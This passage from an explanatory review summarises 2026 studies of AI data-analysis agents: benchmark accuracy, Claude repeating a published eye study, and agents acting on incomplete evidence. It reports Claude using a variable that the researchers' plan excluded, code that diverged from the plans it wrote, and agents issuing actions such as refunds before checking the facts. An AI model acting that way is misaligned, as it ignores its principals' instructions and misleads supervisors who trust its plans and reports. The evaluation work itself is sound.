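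The prepared statistics included a fitted model that estimates the effect of each column and of pairs of columns. They raised the average score on effects by 26 points but barely changed the score on data quality. The models could already run any calculation in Python, so the statistics probably helped mainly by providing a good choice of method. However, the fitted model estimates exactly the kinds of effect planted in the benchmark, so the gain might be smaller for other patterns.

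The wording of the questions also affected accuracy. With Python alone, the models correctly answered 51.0% of the questions about effects worded in data-science terms, but 32.8% of those worded in business language. Part of that gap comes from ambiguous business wording. "Which pairs of features behave unexpectedly when considered together?" is used for three different planted patterns, and a model that reports some other odd pair gets no credit. On data quality, the models did slightly better with the business wording.

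### Claude repeats a published eye study

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, followed an analysis from the research question to the written report. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the public data from a 12-year study of a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The data cover 7,802 eyes, which they call patients in the abstract. One outcome was how long an eye took to reach good vision, defined as at least 70 letters on a standard chart.

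There were 27 runs, split evenly among three Claude products with different degrees of autonomy. In nine, Claude only proposed research questions. In another nine, it wrote a statistical plan from a short description of the outcomes and carried it out. In the last nine, it carried out a plan written by the researchers.

| Stage | What went well | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Research questions | Graders gave the 18 questions an average of 4.2 out of 5 for importance | Three needed data that the file lacked |
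| Statistical plan | All nine plans chose the right main methods | Some were vague about how to treat vision scores or the number of injections |
| Selecting the eyes | Seven of eight completed runs with the researchers' plan selected the right number | Seven of nine runs with Claude's own plan left out 184 eyes |
| Running the statistics | Median times agreed almost exactly across the 17 completed runs | All eight completed runs with the researchers' plan used a variable that the plan excluded |
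| Reporting | Nearly all result summaries matched the computed output | Two of the 17 longer narratives had clinically meaningful errors, and seven had minor problems |

The 184 eyes were missing because the code used a strict inequality, such as "greater than", where the published analysis used "greater than or equal to". Omitting these eyes, 3% of the total, hardly changed the median time to good vision, so the error was not apparent from the main result. Repeating the analysis would not have helped much either, because independent runs made the same mistake.

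The researchers' plan fixed the selection, but Claude then made a different error. In the plan, the researchers instructed Claude to leave the number of injections out of the main model and explained why, but Claude included it every time. In the published analysis, the rate at which eyes reached good vision was 43% higher for every five extra letters an eye could read at the start. In four of the eight runs, Claude's estimate of that increase was between 22% and 26%.

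Claude's two best plans led to two of the worst analyses. One script crashed, and the other included the injection count that its plan had ruled out. The least detailed plan led to the right number of eyes and almost the right effect. A supervisor therefore has to check the code, because one who read only the plan would have approved an analysis that Claude did not run.

Wu and colleagues found these errors by comparing each result with the published one and then reading the code of every run that differed. The reviewer had six years' experience of clinical data analysis, and the author of the original analysis confirmed the findings. An analyst with a new question can't make this comparison because there is no published result. One faulty run looked better than the original because it split the data into 83,088 rows instead of 35,949, which raised a measure of how well the model ranks eyes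 by outcome from 0.749 to 0.867. The output of the same run included the conclusion that eyes with better initial vision kept good vision for a shorter time. It described this as paradoxical but still presented it as a finding, although an eye doctor would probably have questioned it at once.

Matching the published analysis doesn't prove that a result is right. Later checks showed that the published statistical model violated one of its assumptions and did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient. Claude's runs repeated both faults. When the researchers asked for diagnostic checks, Claude carried them out in 17 of 18 runs, so it was able to do them but had not done so unprompted. The study tested one AI model on one carefully cleaned dataset, and its error rates may not carry over to other models or datasets.

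### Correct facts, wrong choice

A model can also read all the relevant facts correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. Zhang's argument that software should combine facts under rules relies partly on a study of fast decision models, most of which pick from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested 17 such systems and a reasoning model, GPT-6.1, on 19,663 situations from simulated homes, customer service and other tasks. They asked each system what to do next and, separately, factual questions about the same situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded. The six most accurate systems answered every factual question correctly in 73% to 85% of the situations where they chose a wrong action.

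That doesn't prove that the choice was at fault, because the questions may have missed a fact that mattered. Li and colleagues therefore generated 1,200 situations in which four facts and an ordered list of rules determine the right action. JEV, a commercial system, answered the factual questions almost perfectly but chose the right action only 79.1% of the time. It reached 96.8% when its own factual answers were added to the prompt as a summary, and ordinary code that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%. Another system, Clef, chose the right action 74.7% of the time with the summary, while code applied to its answers was right 100% of the time. Clef evidently had trouble applying the rules even when the prompt contained the facts.

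GPT-6.1, by contrast, chose correctly about as often without a summary (92.8%) as with one (93.1%). Most of its errors came from misreading facts, and its summaries repeated those mistakes. Code using the same summaries would have received the same wrong facts, so moving the choice into software helps only if the model reads facts more accurately than it chooses based on them.

Real tasks seldom come with a complete list of rules, and software that applies written rules can't decide what the agent should be trying to do. On 644 situations in a simulated home, giving JEV the correct facts raised its accuracy by 5.3 points, while telling it the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, raised it by 16.3 points. On its own, JEV chose the right sub-goal only 66.8% of the time.

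Zhang notes that the study covers choices among supplied options, not questions about data, so it doesn't measure how often data agents fail this way. It also overstates the strongest model's failures. In one text game, GPT-6.1 took some actions that were counted as wrong even though it had read every fact correctly, and 96% of these were as good as the expected ones.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

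Some agents act on what they find. For example, a customer might ask an agent to refund a duplicate charge and send a confirmation message. Before issuing the refund, the agent should establish which charge the customer means, that it is a duplicate, and that it qualifies for a refund. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 cases like this in six areas, including healthcare and finance. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two agent frameworks.

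When the agents only had to judge whether to allow, block or defer a proposed action, they were right 78% to 98% of the time. When they had to gather the evidence themselves and then take a single action, they succeeded only 31% to 61% of the time. Most of these failures occurred before the agent had all the evidence. In the single-action runs where an agent acted, it acted too early 37% to 67% of the time, depending on the model and framework. When an agent gathered all the evidence it needed first, it acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten combinations of model and framework. When the right outcome was to do nothing, agents often stopped before finding out why.

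The scoring program keeps an evidence ledger that records each fact the agent has established, the tool call it came from and the record it describes. Reading that one charge was $49.99 does not establish the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal. A refund of the right amount for the right charge fails if the agent did not check the charge first, although a check of only the final state of the accounts would count it as correct. The agents never see the ledger, so it affected only how they were scored.

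A separate test by Lin and colleagues comes closer to showing whether agents act better when they have the evidence in front of them. The researchers made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases. Three agents each still acted in about half of the cases. In nearly all of these runs, the agent called the tool that should have returned the record, but it may not have noticed that the record was missing before it acted. When the researchers presented the relevant tool responses together, the number of cases in which each agent acted fell from 23 to 18, from 20 to 14 and from 23 to 13, but only the last drop was clearly larger than chance would explain. A warning that missing evidence doesn't make an action safe had no clear effect on any of the agents.

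### Does anyone inspect the record?

A figure from a tool comes with a query and a log, and may be exact to the penny. This makes it look as if someone has checked it, so people may trust it more than they should. The specification is at least on record, so anyone can find the fault in it. A miscount by the model is harder to trace. The model's written reasoning can show that it stopped partway through a list, but that text may not reflect what the network computed, and it contains no single condition that a reader can correct. Wu and colleagues could trace the 184 missing eyes to one inequality, but they knew to look for it because they had the right total.

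Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, tested how people judge claims when they can see where the numbers came from. In their opening example, a chatbot reports that 31.30% of a shop's mobile visitors from South Africa abandon their sessions between adding something to a cart and reaching the checkout. The chatbot subtracted the 36% of those visitors who reached the checkout from the 67.3% who added something to a cart, so its figure is a share of all mobile visitors from South Africa. Among those who added something to a cart, 46.5% left (31.3 divided by 67.3). A shop manager needs to know which group the percentage describes, so the researchers' software displays the filters and steps when someone points at the number.

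In the first experiment, 90 people rated ten correct statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 for people who saw no explanation, 2.44 for those who saw Python code and 2.55 for those who saw the steps. The code raised trust almost as much as the steps, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never done any. Seeing code probably reassured some of them even though they could not check it.

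The second experiment had 90 new participants, and four of the ten statements were deliberately wrong. One gave 45% as the share of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 that came from email, when the figure was for all ages. People who saw the steps rated the wrong statements as less accurate than people who saw code or nothing. Law and colleagues consider this consistent with appropriate reliance on AI. But the software had already marked the wrong claims in red, along with the step that contradicted them. The experiment shows that people heed a warning, but not whether they would notice a missing age filter without one.

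Without such markings, people often miss errors. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave marketing and sales staff plain-language accounts of eight AI analyses. Every task included a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best performers received a bonus. Even so, the ten people in the first survey did not consistently find any flaw, and each missed some serious ones. They were better at criticizing what the accounts contained than at noticing omissions. For example, most did not notice that an explanation of sales peaks ignored holidays, which a marketer should know about.

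More people noticed one obvious flaw when the analysis was laid out as separate steps. The AI was asked about the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people who read the analysis in ordinary paragraphs noticed this, compared with eight of nine in a second survey that used separate steps. When each step also came with alternative methods, only four of nine noticed. These groups are small, and some of the flaws on Virk and Liu's list are closer to possible improvements than to errors.

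Scientists who write code for their own research also seem to check AI output informally. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers described a recent task they had done with AI. About 53% mentioned running the code, 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably linked to the checks they described. Each account is a recollection of a single task, and the researchers may have done more than they wrote down. But running code mainly shows that it executes. According to *Human-Data Interaction, Exploration, and Visualization Systems in the AI Era* (2026), AI-generated joins and totals can execute without matching the intended analysis.

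O'Brien and colleagues also describe an earlier study of 22 professional analysts who did inspect AI analyses. The analysts first checked what the tool had done and, when something looked off, considered whether the result made sense. This makes plausible errors the most dangerous kind, and Zhang cites the same study as evidence that analysts miss them. *VArify* (2026), which describes a system for checking AI answers in food science, cites a finding that even experts on knowledge graphs could trust wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking visualizations.

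The reply to the objection is therefore right about what a record makes possible, but there is little sign that ordinary users take advantage of it. A record may help more when software uses it to ask the user a specific question. Zhang proposes an "interpretation record" that lists the agent's assumptions, such as the population, the period and how to treat duplicates. The agent would run the plausible interpretations and consult the user only if the answers differed materially. For the abandoned carts, the interpretations give 31.3% and 46.5%, so the agent would ask the manager which group of visitors to count.
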